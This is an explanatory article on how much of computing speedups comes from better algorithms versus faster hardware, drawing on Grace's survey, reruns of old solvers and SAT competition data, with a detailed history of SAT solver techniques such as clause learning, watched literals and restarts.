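# How unevenly algorithms improve: evidence from SAT solving, integer factoring and physics simulation

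## What is being measured, and how algorithms are separated from hardware

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a class of problems, such as sorting a list or finding the prime factors of a number. Since the 1970s, the time needed for many standard computations has fallen by factors of thousands or even millions, partly because engineers built faster machines and partly because researchers found better algorithms or wrote better code for existing ones. For a few problems, the records are good enough to compare the two contributions. They include SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true/false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, as well as factoring large whole numbers, simulating physical systems, and linear and integer programming. Linear programming searches for the best plan under a set of linear constraints, and integer programming also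 requires some quantities to be whole numbers.

Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered such records to study whether algorithms improve smoothly or in lumps, and how gains from better algorithms compare with those from better hardware. Grace wrote the survey as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. An artificial mind would be software, so the history of software improvement might help to predict how fast such a mind could improve.

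Grace examined six domains: SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, operations research (mostly integer programming) and machine learning. Grace estimated that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. Improvement looked incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years.

The 50-to-100-percent range is a judgement across very unlike series, and Grace described the survey as a collection of first glances. Integer programming solvers had doubled in speed every year, while SAT solvers in recent competitions had gained 5 to 15 percent a year. Progress was also uneven within a single integer programming solver, with some versions bringing more than five times as much as others. For factoring, Grace could not tell how much of the advance came from hardware, and the physics data did not show whether progress was smooth.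 Later repetitions of the range add little. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, takes the same range from Grace and gives it "with low confidence".

Grace also warned that the sample is probably too favourable to algorithms. People notice, benchmark and write about a problem partly because it is improving quickly. The physics figures, for example, came from a volume arguing for more support for large-scale simulation, and integer programming drew attention because of its speedups. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than the vaguer ones users care about, because developers aim at the measure. Grace advised trusting competitions over retrospective comparisons, preferring problems that somebody singled out early, and treating most of the estimates as optimistic.

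Selection may also hide sudden jumps in progress. A reader who commented on a 2021 proposal to measure progress in chess programs objected that long, consistent data series exist only for some kinds of problems, because a problem solved by a single breakthrough never accumulates decades of steady data. The same sample could therefore exaggerate how fast algorithms improve and understate how unevenly they do it.

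A much wider survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), gives some idea of the first bias. It examined 113 problems from across computer science, whether or not they were known as success stories. According to the summary in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), 14 percent of the problems had seen dramatic improvement and 30 to 43 percent had improved at least as fast as Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in the number of components on a chip. Around half had barely improved. Later work found that about half of the problems already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as theory permits, so many of those that barely improved never could have improved much. In 2010 the US president's science advisers said that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors, a remark quoted in *Measuring the Pace of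 Innovation*, but this was true of only some problems.

### Splitting a speedup in two

The *algorithmic gain* is the factor by which a task gets cheaper on unchanged hardware because the method or its code improved. MIRI (2013) used nearly the same definition when it announced Grace's survey: better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. The *hardware gain* is the factor by which the same program runs faster, or more cheaply, on newer machines. In the simplest case the two multiply:

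total speedup = algorithmic gain × hardware gain

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to speak of shares:

log(total speedup) = log(algorithmic gain) + log(hardware gain)

In an invented example, a program takes 8,000 seconds to solve a scheduling problem in 2000. Twenty years later, the same program takes 400 seconds on a new machine, and a newer program takes 40 seconds on that machine. Hardware contributes a 20-fold speedup and algorithms a 10-fold speedup, for a total of 200-fold. In base-10 logarithms that is 1.30 + 1.00 = 2.30, so algorithms account for 43 percent of the progress.

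Grace's headline result makes most sense on this logarithmic scale. If hardware became 1,000 times faster, an algorithmic gain "50 percent as large" is a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), not 500.

Separating algorithmic gains from hardware gains in real programs requires running unchanged code on old and new machines. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) used a routine in CPLEX, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs. The routine took exactly the same number of iterations in an old version and a new one, so its code had presumably not changed significantly. They ran it on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster on average. The speedup ranged from about 15 to more than 45 times on individual problems, and it halved when the modern machine's other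 cores were busy. Using 20 as the hardware gain, they estimated that algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs, for combined speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

### Where the split fails

In the invented case, the multiplication holds only if the newer program would also have been ten times faster than the old one on the old machine. If the newer program keeps large tables in memory and the old machine has too little memory for them, it might take 4,000 seconds there, which is only twice as fast as the old program.

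| | Old machine | New machine | Hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 8,000 s | 400 s | 20 |
| New program | 4,000 s | 40 s | 100 |
| Algorithmic gain | 2 | 10 | total: 200 |

Someone who swaps the hardware first and the software second finds a hardware gain of 20 and an algorithmic gain of 10. Someone who swaps the software first finds an algorithmic gain of 2 and a hardware gain of 100. Both calculations are correct and both multiply to 200, yet algorithms get 43 percent of the credit in one and 13 percent in the other. The full decomposition needs a third factor, the interaction:

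total speedup = algorithmic gain on the old machine × hardware gain of the old program × interaction

Here the total speedup of 200 is 2 × 20 × 5, where 2 is the gain from the new program on the old machine, 20 is the gain from the new machine with the old program, and 5 is the interaction. The interaction is the ratio of the two algorithmic gains (10 ÷ 2) or, equally, of the two hardware gains (100 ÷ 20). When it equals 1, it makes no difference whether the program or the machine is replaced first. Here the extra factor of 5 needs both the new program and the new machine, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Taking geometric means divides it evenly, giving an algorithmic gain of about 4.5 and a hardware gain of about 45, but this is a convention. Most researchers compare old and new programs on a modern machine, because it is the one they have, and this attributes the whole interaction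 to algorithms.

Filling in all four cells with real measurements is hard work, since somebody has to find a working old computer. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did it. They gave three old and three recent SAT solvers the same 200 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds each, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. The cells give the average percentage of formulas solved:

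| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3 | 40.0 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8 | 95.5 |

The new machine added about 14 percentage points for the old solvers and 49 for the recent ones. If the gains from hardware and solvers had been additive, recent solvers on the new machine would have reached about 60 percent.

The cells give percentages of formulas solved, not speeds. A formula counts as solved whether the program took one second or 899, and if many formulas lie just beyond the time limit, a modest extra speedup can raise the percentage a lot. The extra 35 points therefore do not show how large the interaction in speed was. The results for individual solvers are more suggestive. The winner of the 2019 SAT Race solved the most formulas of the three recent solvers on the new machine and the fewest on the old one, which Fichte and colleagues suspected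 was partly due to tuning for modern hardware. The new machine also helped the old solvers unequally, taking one from 37 formulas to 93 and another from 73 to 76.

Besides memory and tuning, another cause is that the running time of better algorithms often grows more slowly with the size of the *instance*, the concrete problem that a user gives to the solver. Say an old method needs n³ steps on an instance of size n, and a new one needs 100n². At n = 100 they tie. At n = 1,000 the new method is 10 times faster, and at n = 100,000 it is 1,000 times faster. The algorithmic gain therefore depends on instance size, and since people with faster machines take on larger instances, the gain they observe grows as hardware improves. In linear programming, Koch and colleagues recount an earlier test of CPLEX versions from 1997 to 2001, in which the average speedup over 677 instances was 2.3 but the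 speedup on models with more than 500,000 rows was over 20.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) proposes an experiment to distinguish the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. In the first match, the old chess program would run on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter would find how little computation the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program would run on modern hardware, and the experimenter would find how much computation the old program needs to keep up. The first match measures improvement at the job the old program was built for. The second also includes whatever later programs gained by adapting to larger machines. Christiano expected the usual estimates of software progress to fall between the two.

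Some evidence for the adaptation effect comes from slow computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how well the modern chess program Stockfish 8 would have played on older and older machines. Its advantage over the programs of the time shrank on computers from the era of the 386 processor, which were too slow for any method to achieve much.

Language models have the same problem. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the largest algorithmic gains grew with the amount of computation in a training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore calls the usual formula, capability as algorithms times computation, misspecified. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from separate improvements don't multiply. A set of changes that would have produced a 21.7-fold gain if they did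 produced a 7.9-fold gain together. In integer programming, components can reinforce or substitute for one another. One step that simplifies a problem can let another simplify it further, but if a developer switches a component off, the others often make up part of the loss.

### Units, lumps and jumps

Whether progress looks steady depends on the unit. Suppose a program's running time on some task falls from 1,000 seconds to 100, then to 10, then to 1, over three successive periods. Measured in seconds, the savings shrink from 900 to 90 to 9, but measured in logarithms of seconds, they are equal. Now suppose, as a simplification, that factoring a number becomes ten times harder with every ten extra digits. The same tenfold improvements would then add ten digits per period to what a fixed budget can factor. A plot of digits would show a straight line, even though the machine and the method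 had together become a thousand times better. Grace made the general point that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

The Elo scale turns the difference between two chess players' ratings into an expected score, but halving a program's computation does not always lower its rating by the same number of points. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) repeatedly halved the computation available to Stockfish 8. The first halving, from a high level, lowered its rating by 14 points, while the last, at a very low level, lowered it by 335.

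The share of progress credited to hardware depends on how progress is measured. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish and gave the old version eight times the computation, roughly the increase that eight years of better processors had provided at a similar price. The old version gained 189 points, which was half of the 379-point gap between the versions on a public rating list, but only 30 percent of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, which match versions of the program against each other and inflate the differences. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one, so, measured in computation, the algorithms contributed five doublings and the hardware three.

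The outcomes that users want may improve at yet another rate. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration took exponential growth in computing power. Computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. Grace estimated that algorithmic gains are 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains, which would put hardware's share between a half and two thirds, toward the low end of the 49 to 94 percent range. The two estimates use different measures, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

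*Lumpiness* is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. A program that doubles in speed every year for ten years improves about a thousandfold. So does one that improves 500-fold in one year and twofold over the other nine, so lumpiness can't be inferred from the total alone. A *jump* is a single step equal to several years of progress at the series' earlier rate. If the best chess rating normally rises by 50 points a year and one new program adds 200, the jump is equal to four years of progress. The number of jumps depends on the threshold chosen. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no step of more than ten years in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018, and one of four years in 2008. These ratings therefore contain at least one jump if the threshold is three years, but none if it is ten.

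Expressing a step in years only partly removes its dependence on units. The analyst still has to extend the earlier trend, and a straight line fitted to seconds gives a different forecast from one fitted to their logarithms. A sensible choice is the unit in which the earlier trend was closest to a straight line.

Averaging matters as much, because it can make progress look smoother. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, looked at 21 years of integer programming solvers and found that speed doubled every 13 months, a pace they called surprisingly consistent. They attribute part of this smoothness to the benchmark, which pools many problems of varying difficulty. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a single release in the same line of commercial solvers that brought an almost tenfold speedup, which would have taken about three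 and a half years at the average pace. Individual problems also improve unevenly. In the experience of Koch and colleagues, an integer program goes from unsolvable to solved, nearly always through a better algorithm, and is then solved steadily faster until everyone considers it easy. Grace's smooth curves are therefore compatible with a history full of breakthroughs on particular problems.

### Reruns, competitions and records

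The cleanest way to isolate the algorithmic gain is a *fixed-hardware rerun*, in which old and new programs attempt the same instances on the same machine. Old programs can be hard to run or find, however. Fichte and colleagues could not get BerkMin, a successful solver of the early 2000s, to run on any fairly recent version of Linux, and the source code of another, siege, seems to be lost. Koch and colleagues thought such comparisons could span about 20 years at most. Collections of test instances also favour the newer program, because people add problems that the solvers of the day found difficult, and developers then spend years tuning their programs on them.

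The measured speedup also depends on the *timeout*, the limit after which the experimenter stops a run and counts the instance as unsolved. If the old program is still running after an hour and the new one finished in four seconds, the speedup is at least 900. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that recording the old run as exactly one hour makes the old program look better than it was. Some benchmarks correct for this with a penalty, recording a timeout as ten or a hundred times the limit, but the result then depends heavily on the penalty. Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers on 240 integer programs, using the same solvers, problems and computer throughout. With a one-hour limit and no penalty, the speedup was 37. Raising the limit to 24 hours increased it to 335, and adding a hundredfold penalty increased it to 8,125.

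They preferred to report two numbers. The new solvers were about 50 times faster on instances that both generations could solve within a day, and only the new solvers could finish 149 of the 240 instances (62 percent). Reporting both numbers is more honest than giving a single figure, but the factor of 50 still comes only from the instances where progress was smallest.

Competition organisers choose the problems and the limits before anyone knows how the programs will do, which Grace valued. Comparing results from different years is harder because the problems, the limits and the computers all change. Grace found much faster improvement in the SAT competitions between 2009 and 2011 than between 2007 and 2009, but the organisers used newer processors with sixteen times the memory in 2011. Grace doubted that the new machines explained the whole difference.

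Part of the four-year step in chess that AI Impacts counted on the Swedish association's rating list probably came from faster hardware. Around the end of 2008, the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and in the same update a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The effects of the computer and the program can't be separated using that list alone. Grace compared it with two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware. Those lists also rose sharply at the time, so the new program did produce a real step. But they rose by close to 120 points less, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list had gained from the faster computer.

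Records have no limits at all. A team that wants to factor the largest number yet may use as many computers as it can pay for and run them for as long as it likes, so effort enters as another factor:

size of the computation within reach = algorithmic gain × hardware gain × growth in effort

By Grace's count, the factoring record rose by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while the computer time used to set the records grew roughly ten-thousandfold. A team with a hundred times as much computer time can factor a longer number using the same algorithm. To isolate the algorithmic gain, one needs to measure the computation behind each record in a common unit such as the *core-year*, the work that one processor core does in a year. This unit is not fully stable, because cores improve, and the computation for older records was reported in other units, which Grace could convert only roughly.

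Factoring records do have a firm date and a result that anyone can check by multiplication. Grace suggested that sudden jumps in series like these most likely aren't caused by a change in the number of people working on the problem, since that number probably stays about the same over a few years. This seems reasonable for a field with many independent groups, but less so for factoring records, where one team with a large budget can multiply the effort behind a single result.

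## How SAT solvers work and which ideas made them faster

Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give a small example of a formula that a SAT solver might try to make true. With simpler variable names, it is:

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z)

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each bracketed group is a *clause*, and each variable or negated variable inside it is a *literal*. The formula is true if every clause contains at least one true literal. Setting x and y to true and z to false makes the formula true, because y satisfies three of the clauses and ¬z satisfies the other. Solvers take formulas in this form as input, and a standard translation converts any logical formula to it without changing whether a solution exists.

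Chip designers, for instance, write a formula that can be satisfied only if a circuit can misbehave within a given number of steps. A satisfying assignment describes the fault. If none exists, the circuit is safe for that many steps, so proving that there is no solution is as useful as finding one.

Each added variable doubles the number of possible assignments, so a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every formula would give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method. Progress has come on formulas from practical applications, which tend to have structure that a solver can exploit.

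### Backtracking search

The older method, DPLL, dates from the early 1960s and takes its name from Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable that has no value yet and give it one. This is a *decision*.
2. Look for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The last literal must then be true. Setting it may force further values, so repeat until nothing more follows. This is *propagation*.
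3. If all the literals of some clause are false, there is a contradiction. Go back to the latest decision whose other value is still untried, undo everything since, and switch to that value.
4. Stop when every variable has a value (the formula is satisfiable) or when a contradiction leaves no decision to switch (it is unsatisfiable).

Suppose the solver first sets z to true in the example, which satisfies the first and last clauses. It then sets x to true. Now ¬x ∨ y forces y to be true, while ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z forces y to be false, which is a contradiction. The solver switches x to false, and every clause then holds whatever y is.

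DPLL keeps no record of why a branch failed. Suppose an early decision about p makes a contradiction unavoidable whenever d is true, and the solver makes twenty unrelated decisions before it reaches d. After each failure it changes the most recent decision, which had nothing to do with the contradiction, so it could reach the same contradiction about a million times, once for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of the unrelated variables.

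### Clause learning

In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented GRASP, a solver that records the cause of each contradiction as a new clause, a technique called *clause learning*. Stallman and Sussman had used a form of it for circuit analysis in 1977, and Bayardo and Schrag soon proposed it for SAT independently. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) credits GRASP with adding a way to use the chain of forced values to find much shorter clauses.

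Their handbook chapter contains a conflict small enough to work by hand. A solver has made four decisions. The second made p false and the third made q false, while the first and fourth concerned variables that don't matter here. The fifth decision makes a false. Among the formula's clauses are these six, again with simpler names:

| Clause | What follows |
|---|---|
| a ∨ q ∨ ¬b | b is false |
| a ∨ ¬c | c is false |
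| b ∨ c ∨ d | d is true |
| ¬d ∨ ¬e | e is false |
| p ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬f | f is false |
| e ∨ f | contradiction |

DPLL would switch a to true and carry on. A clause-learning solver first works backwards from the contradiction. The clause e ∨ f failed because e and f were both false. Setting d to true had forced e to be false, and setting d to true and p to false had forced f to be false. That combination of d and p therefore causes a contradiction whatever values the other variables have, so the solver forbids it by adding the clause ¬d ∨ p.

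Each backward step is a *resolution*. It takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and merges them without that variable. Merging e ∨ f with ¬d ∨ ¬e gives ¬d ∨ f, and merging that with p ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬f gives ¬d ∨ p. Any assignment that satisfies both original clauses also satisfies the merged one, so learning a clause this way never rules out a solution.

The solver could have traced the conflict further, through b and c back to the decision about a, and learned a ∨ q ∨ p. It stops at d because every chain of forced values from the fifth decision to the contradiction passes through d. Stopping there gives a shorter clause, and shorter clauses rule out more assignments. The clause ¬d ∨ p rules out a quarter of all assignments, while a ∨ q ∨ p rules out an eighth.

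The original six clauses also ruled out those assignments, but only implicitly. When p is false, propagation on the original clauses alone doesn't assign d a value. Adding the new clause lets propagation set d to false immediately, so the solver never tries the assignments that lead to the contradiction.

The new clause also shows how far back the solver can go. Its only variable besides d is p, which got its value at the second decision, so the solver can discard the third, fourth and fifth decisions and make d false. Chaff, a solver from 2001, always jumps back like this. GRASP would have stayed at the fifth level and switched the value of a, jumping back only if that also failed.

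Clause learning made more searches feasible because a solver no longer has to rediscover the same contradiction under every combination of irrelevant decisions. In *GRASP*, their fuller 1999 description of the solver, Marques-Silva and Sakallah estimated that some single jumps may have saved it from visiting millions of points in the search.

Handling stored clauses also took a lot of time. Marques-Silva and Sakallah ran GRASP on formulas from circuit testing and varied the maximum length of the clauses it could store from 0 to 100 literals. Raising the limit reduced backtracking. Running time also fell at first, but it rose again beyond a limit of about 30 literals because the solver spent more time handling its stored clauses than they saved. On some other formulas, GRASP searched about as much as a simpler solver but took longer. Its designers suggested using it for hard formulas on which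 simpler solvers had already failed.

### Chaff and the cost of each step

A solver spends most of its time on propagation, more than 90 percent for most problems according to Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues in *Chaff*. GRASP kept a list of all the clauses containing each variable and went through that list whenever the variable got a value. Clause learning makes these lists longer with every contradiction.

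Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. A clause with 50 literals can't force a value until 49 of them are false, yet a solver that counts false literals may update the clause's count 49 times and then reverse those updates when it backtracks. Chaff instead *watches* two literals in each clause that aren't false. As long as neither becomes false, the clause can't force a value and the solver ignores it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for an unwatched literal that isn't false to watch instead. If there is none, the other watched literal must be true.

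Backtracking then takes almost no work, because removing values from variables can't make a watched literal false, so the solver leaves the watches where they are. An earlier solver, SATO (1997), also tracked two literals per clause, but its markers could only move towards each other, and the solver had to put them back when it backtracked. Watched literals only make steps faster, and a solver that counts would find the same forced values.

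Chaff's other main idea is a rule for choosing the next variable. Chaff keeps a score for each literal, adds one whenever a new clause contains that literal, and chooses the literal with the highest score. It periodically divides all the scores by a constant, so the search concentrates on variables involved in recent contradictions. If the constant is 2, a clause from three divisions ago counts an eighth as much as a new one. A popular rule at the time picked the literal that appeared most often in clauses not yet satisfied, but a solver that ignores most clauses most of the time doesn't track which ones are satisfied.

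This activity rule takes little computation, since scores change only when the solver learns a clause, but it changes the path of the search. It uses the learned clauses to steer the search toward the difficult parts of the problem, which DPLL could not do, though it doesn't make any new inference available. Moskewicz and colleagues found that the rule made Chaff about ten times faster on their hardest problems. They credited Chaff's speed to efficient engineering of the basic steps, not to more sophisticated learning.

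Clause learning and Chaff's engineering are hard to separate as advances. GRASP took fewer steps, but each one was slower, so whether it saved time overall depended on the formula. With Chaff's watched literals, a long learned clause takes little work until it is close to forcing a variable's value, so a solver can keep many more learned clauses. Chaff also made backtracking faster. In GRASP, the time needed to backtrack depended on the total number of literals in the formula, which was a reason to switch the last decision rather than jump back further. In Chaff, it depends only on how many variables have values, so the solver can jump back after every contradiction.

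The central idea behind the advance dates from 1996, or arguably from 1977, but solvers became much faster on large industrial formulas in 2001, when Chaff solved hard problems from chip design roughly 10 to 100 times faster than GRASP and SATO. A graph of performance would show one step, although the work happened in two stages.

### Restarts and MiniSat

A bad early decision can trap a solver in a hopeless part of the search for a very long time. In 1998 Carla Gomes and colleagues reported that the running times of such searches are highly unpredictable, and that a run has a real chance of taking exponentially longer than any before it. They added some randomness to the search and restarted it from time to time. A *restart* discards all the decisions, but a clause-learning solver keeps its learned clauses, and Chaff also keeps its scores, so the new attempt benefits from the old one.

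Restarts change the order of the search and let the solver correct early mistakes quickly. By default, Chaff may restart thousands of times on a hard formula, although Moskewicz and colleagues often got similar results with restarts switched off. RSat (2007) reduced the work lost in restarts by storing each variable's last value and trying it first the next time, so parts of the formula that the solver has already satisfied usually stay satisfied.

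MiniSat, which Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson described in 2003, combined learning, watched literals, activity scores and restarts. It also shortens learned clauses. If a solver has learned p ∨ r ∨ s, and s was false only because r was false and the clause r ∨ ¬s then forced it, the solver can drop s and store p ∨ r. A shorter clause takes less time to process and excludes more assignments.

MiniSat contains all four main ideas, so researchers can use it to estimate how much each one contributes. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva switched the ideas off one at a time in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers* (2011). They used 1,000 formulas from twelve application fields, shuffled each formula in ten ways, and allowed 1,000 seconds per run.

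| Version of MiniSat | Runs solved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All four ideas | 9,068 |
| No restarts | 8,653 |
| Counters in place of watched literals | 8,409 |
| Older rule for choosing variables | 6,932 |
| No clause learning and no jumps | 4,837 |

Learning matters most by a wide margin, followed by the activity rule. The small loss from removing watched literals is surprising if fast propagation is what made learning worthwhile. Part of the reason is that slowdowns didn't count unless they pushed a run past the time limit. The tests also ran on 3 GHz processors, compared with 336 MHz in the Chaff experiments, and the version without watched literals kept Chaff's other improvements. Removing watched literals cut the number of solved runs from 237 to 113 out of 300 on formulas from cryptanalysis, but caused no loss on those from product configuration. So learning probably depended on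 Chaff's whole design, with the activity rule at least as important as watched literals.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to how much each idea helped when it was new. It measures how much a solver loses when one idea is removed and the others stay in place, which can differ a lot from the original gain. According to the lecture notes *Implementing CDCL*, the parts of a modern solver depend on one another so closely that disabling or mistuning one makes the whole solver less efficient. The choice of formulas also favours the ideas under test, because Katebi and colleagues gave more weight to fields in which SAT solving had recently succeeded and left out random formulas.

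### Which clauses to keep

The main loop has changed little since. In the teaching pseudo-code in *SAT Solving* (Iser, Schreiber and Balyo, 2024), the solver still propagates, analyses the contradiction, adds a clause and backtracks. Restarting and forgetting clauses take one line each, but deciding which clauses to forget has turned out to matter a great deal.

A solver can learn millions of clauses and can't keep them all. GRASP discarded long ones. Chaff marked a clause for deletion once many of its literals no longer had values, and BerkMin (2002) also considered how often a clause had recently helped to produce contradictions. In 2009 Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon introduced a better measure in their solver Glucose. It counts the different decision levels among a clause's literals when the solver learns the clause.

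In the worked conflict, ¬d ∨ p involves two levels, the fifth and the second, while the longer clause a ∨ q ∨ p involves three. Even a long clause can score well if its literals come from few levels, because variables that were assigned together once will often be assigned together again. A couple of decisions may then be enough for the clause to force a variable's value. Glucose keeps the clauses with the lowest level counts and regularly deletes many of the others. It also restarts when its recently learned clauses score worse than its overall average.

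Deleting clauses makes each step faster. The choice of which clauses to delete also affects which regions the solver can skip, because the remaining clauses determine which values propagation can force.

### Simplifying the formula

Solvers can also rewrite the formula. The most useful method removes a variable by resolution. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, illustrate it with five clauses that contain x:

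(¬x ∨ a), (¬x ∨ b), (¬x ∨ c), (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (x ∨ d)

Merging each of the three clauses containing ¬x with each of the two containing x gives six new clauses. Two contain both a variable and its negation, so they are always true and the solver drops them. The remaining four are c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, a ∨ d, b ∨ d and c ∨ d. They have a solution exactly when the original five do, and the formula now has one fewer variable and one fewer clause.

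Davis and Putnam's original 1960 procedure eliminated variables in this way throughout, which can use enormous amounts of memory, so DPLL replaced it. SatElite (2005) brought elimination back as a step before the search, but removed a variable only if the number of clauses didn't grow. PrecoSAT (2009) and CryptoMiniSat (2010) also simplified during the search, when learned clauses may have made new simplifications possible. Solvers limit the time they spend on simplification because some of the rules are slow.

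Eliminating variables mostly makes later steps faster. Adding variables, like clause learning, also extends what the search can do, because ordinary resolution never creates a variable. For example, a solver can take the six clauses that pair each of a, b and c with each of d and e, such as a ∨ d and a ∨ e, and replace them with five by adding a variable x: ¬x ∨ a, ¬x ∨ b, ¬x ∨ c, x ∨ d and x ∨ e. Later clauses can also use x, so one short clause can express what would otherwise take several. Biere and colleagues date this technique to 2012 and an improved version, which breaks ties better, to 2023.

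### Two modes in one solver

Different search strategies work well on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and there is no way to tell in advance which kind a solver has been given. To show that a formula is satisfiable, the solver needs to find just one assignment that satisfies it, so it helps to keep building on an assignment that is nearly complete. Showing that a formula is unsatisfiable requires a proof, and quickly collecting short, reusable clauses helps the solver build one.

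Biere and colleagues trace solvers that switch between two modes back to MapleCOMSPS in 2016. CaDiCaL and Kissat, both from Armin Biere's group, switch between modes in this way. In *focused mode*, which suits unsatisfiable formulas, they restart very often and stay close to recent contradictions. In *stable mode*, which suits satisfiable formulas, they restart rarely.

The 2019 version of CaDiCaL also stores the largest set of values it has reached without a contradiction and tries those values first in later decisions. Kissat (2020) refined and optimised this design. A 2022 variant of Kissat added random walks, which change one variable at a time to try to satisfy more clauses. In the 1990s, a separate family of solvers used such walks to find solutions, but those solvers could never prove that none existed. Kissat uses the walks only to choose values to try and still relies on clause learning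 for proofs. Mode switching and stored values can help a solver find a solution much sooner, although they add no new form of inference.

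## What competitions and reruns of old SAT solvers found

The SAT Competition has taken place every year or two since 2002, and its organisers publish how long each solver took on each formula. Grace analysed the results from 2007, 2009 and 2011, which contain 190,074 running times on 3,015 formulas. Little of this data can be used to measure progress, because the organisers replace most of the formulas between competitions. Of the 1,294 industrial or handmade formulas, only 189 appeared in two consecutive competitions and had a solution time in both.

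For each of these problems, Grace divided the best time by any solver in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one. The ratio averaged 0.75 from 2007 to 2009, which means solving times fell by 13 percent per year, a rate that halves them in about five years. From 2009 to 2011 it averaged 0.41, or 36 percent less time per year, which halves them in about a year and a half. Over both periods the ratio averaged 0.65, or 19 percent less time per year.

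The faster rate comes from only 51 instances, most of them hard, while the slower rate comes from 138. Solving times generally fell faster for hard instances, by 24 percent per year for those that first took over 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent for those that first took under a second. But solving times for easy, medium and hard instances all fell faster after 2009, so the larger share of hard instances can't explain the whole acceleration. The new machines of 2011 probably contributed too.

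Speedups varied widely between instances. When Grace sorted the 189 ratios by size, they lay almost evenly between 0 and 1. If they were exactly even, half the instances would have sped up less than twofold in two years, one in ten more than tenfold, and one in a hundred more than a hundredfold. About 6 percent of the real instances changed by less than 1 percent, and a few took two to ten times longer than before. The choice of average matters with a spread this wide, because evenly spread ratios have an ordinary mean of 0.5, a twofold speedup, but a geometric mean of 0.37, a 2.7-fold speedup.

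Random formulas needed a different method, because the organisers generate new ones each time from the same recipes. About half of the formulas from each recipe are satisfiable, and the two halves take very different amounts of time, so the median jumps about depending on which half it lands in. Grace used the 25th and 75th percentiles instead, for the 25 recipes with results in more than one competition. The table gives the yearly reduction in time, in percent:

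| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13 | 36 | 19 |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6 | 31 | 12 |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23 | 45 | 29 |

At the 25th percentile, most recipes that had taken under a second got slower, while the seven slowest recipes took about an eighth as long as before. There was no such pattern at the 75th percentile.

Grace summarizes the gain as 5 to 15 percent a year, the figure people tend to repeat. Only one of the three pooled figures in Grace's own tables (12, 19 and 29 percent) falls inside that range. The range fits the slow first period better. The tables also measure time saved, and taking 19 percent less time means running 24 percent faster.

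Some features of the method make progress look slower than it was. Grace left timeouts out of the averages, so an instance that no solver finished in 2007 but one finished in 2009 doesn't count. An instance that a solver finished unusually fast in the first year also lowers the average improvement, because such luck rarely repeats. Progress could also look faster than it was, because the organisers publish the instances and developers can tune their solvers to them. Grace thought this effect was small because solvers improved more on random formulas, which developers can't tune to individually, than on repeated ones. In the table, that is true only at the 75th percentile.

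### Marques-Silva's historical times

João Marques-Silva, one of the two designers of GRASP, collected solving times that give a far more dramatic impression. Grace reprinted them. The times are in seconds:

| Instance | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aim200-2_0-no-1 | over 3,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| pret150_25 | over 3,000 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| bf1355-638 | 1,805.21 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
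| dubois100 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| ssa2670-136 | 40.66 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 2dlx__bug005 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
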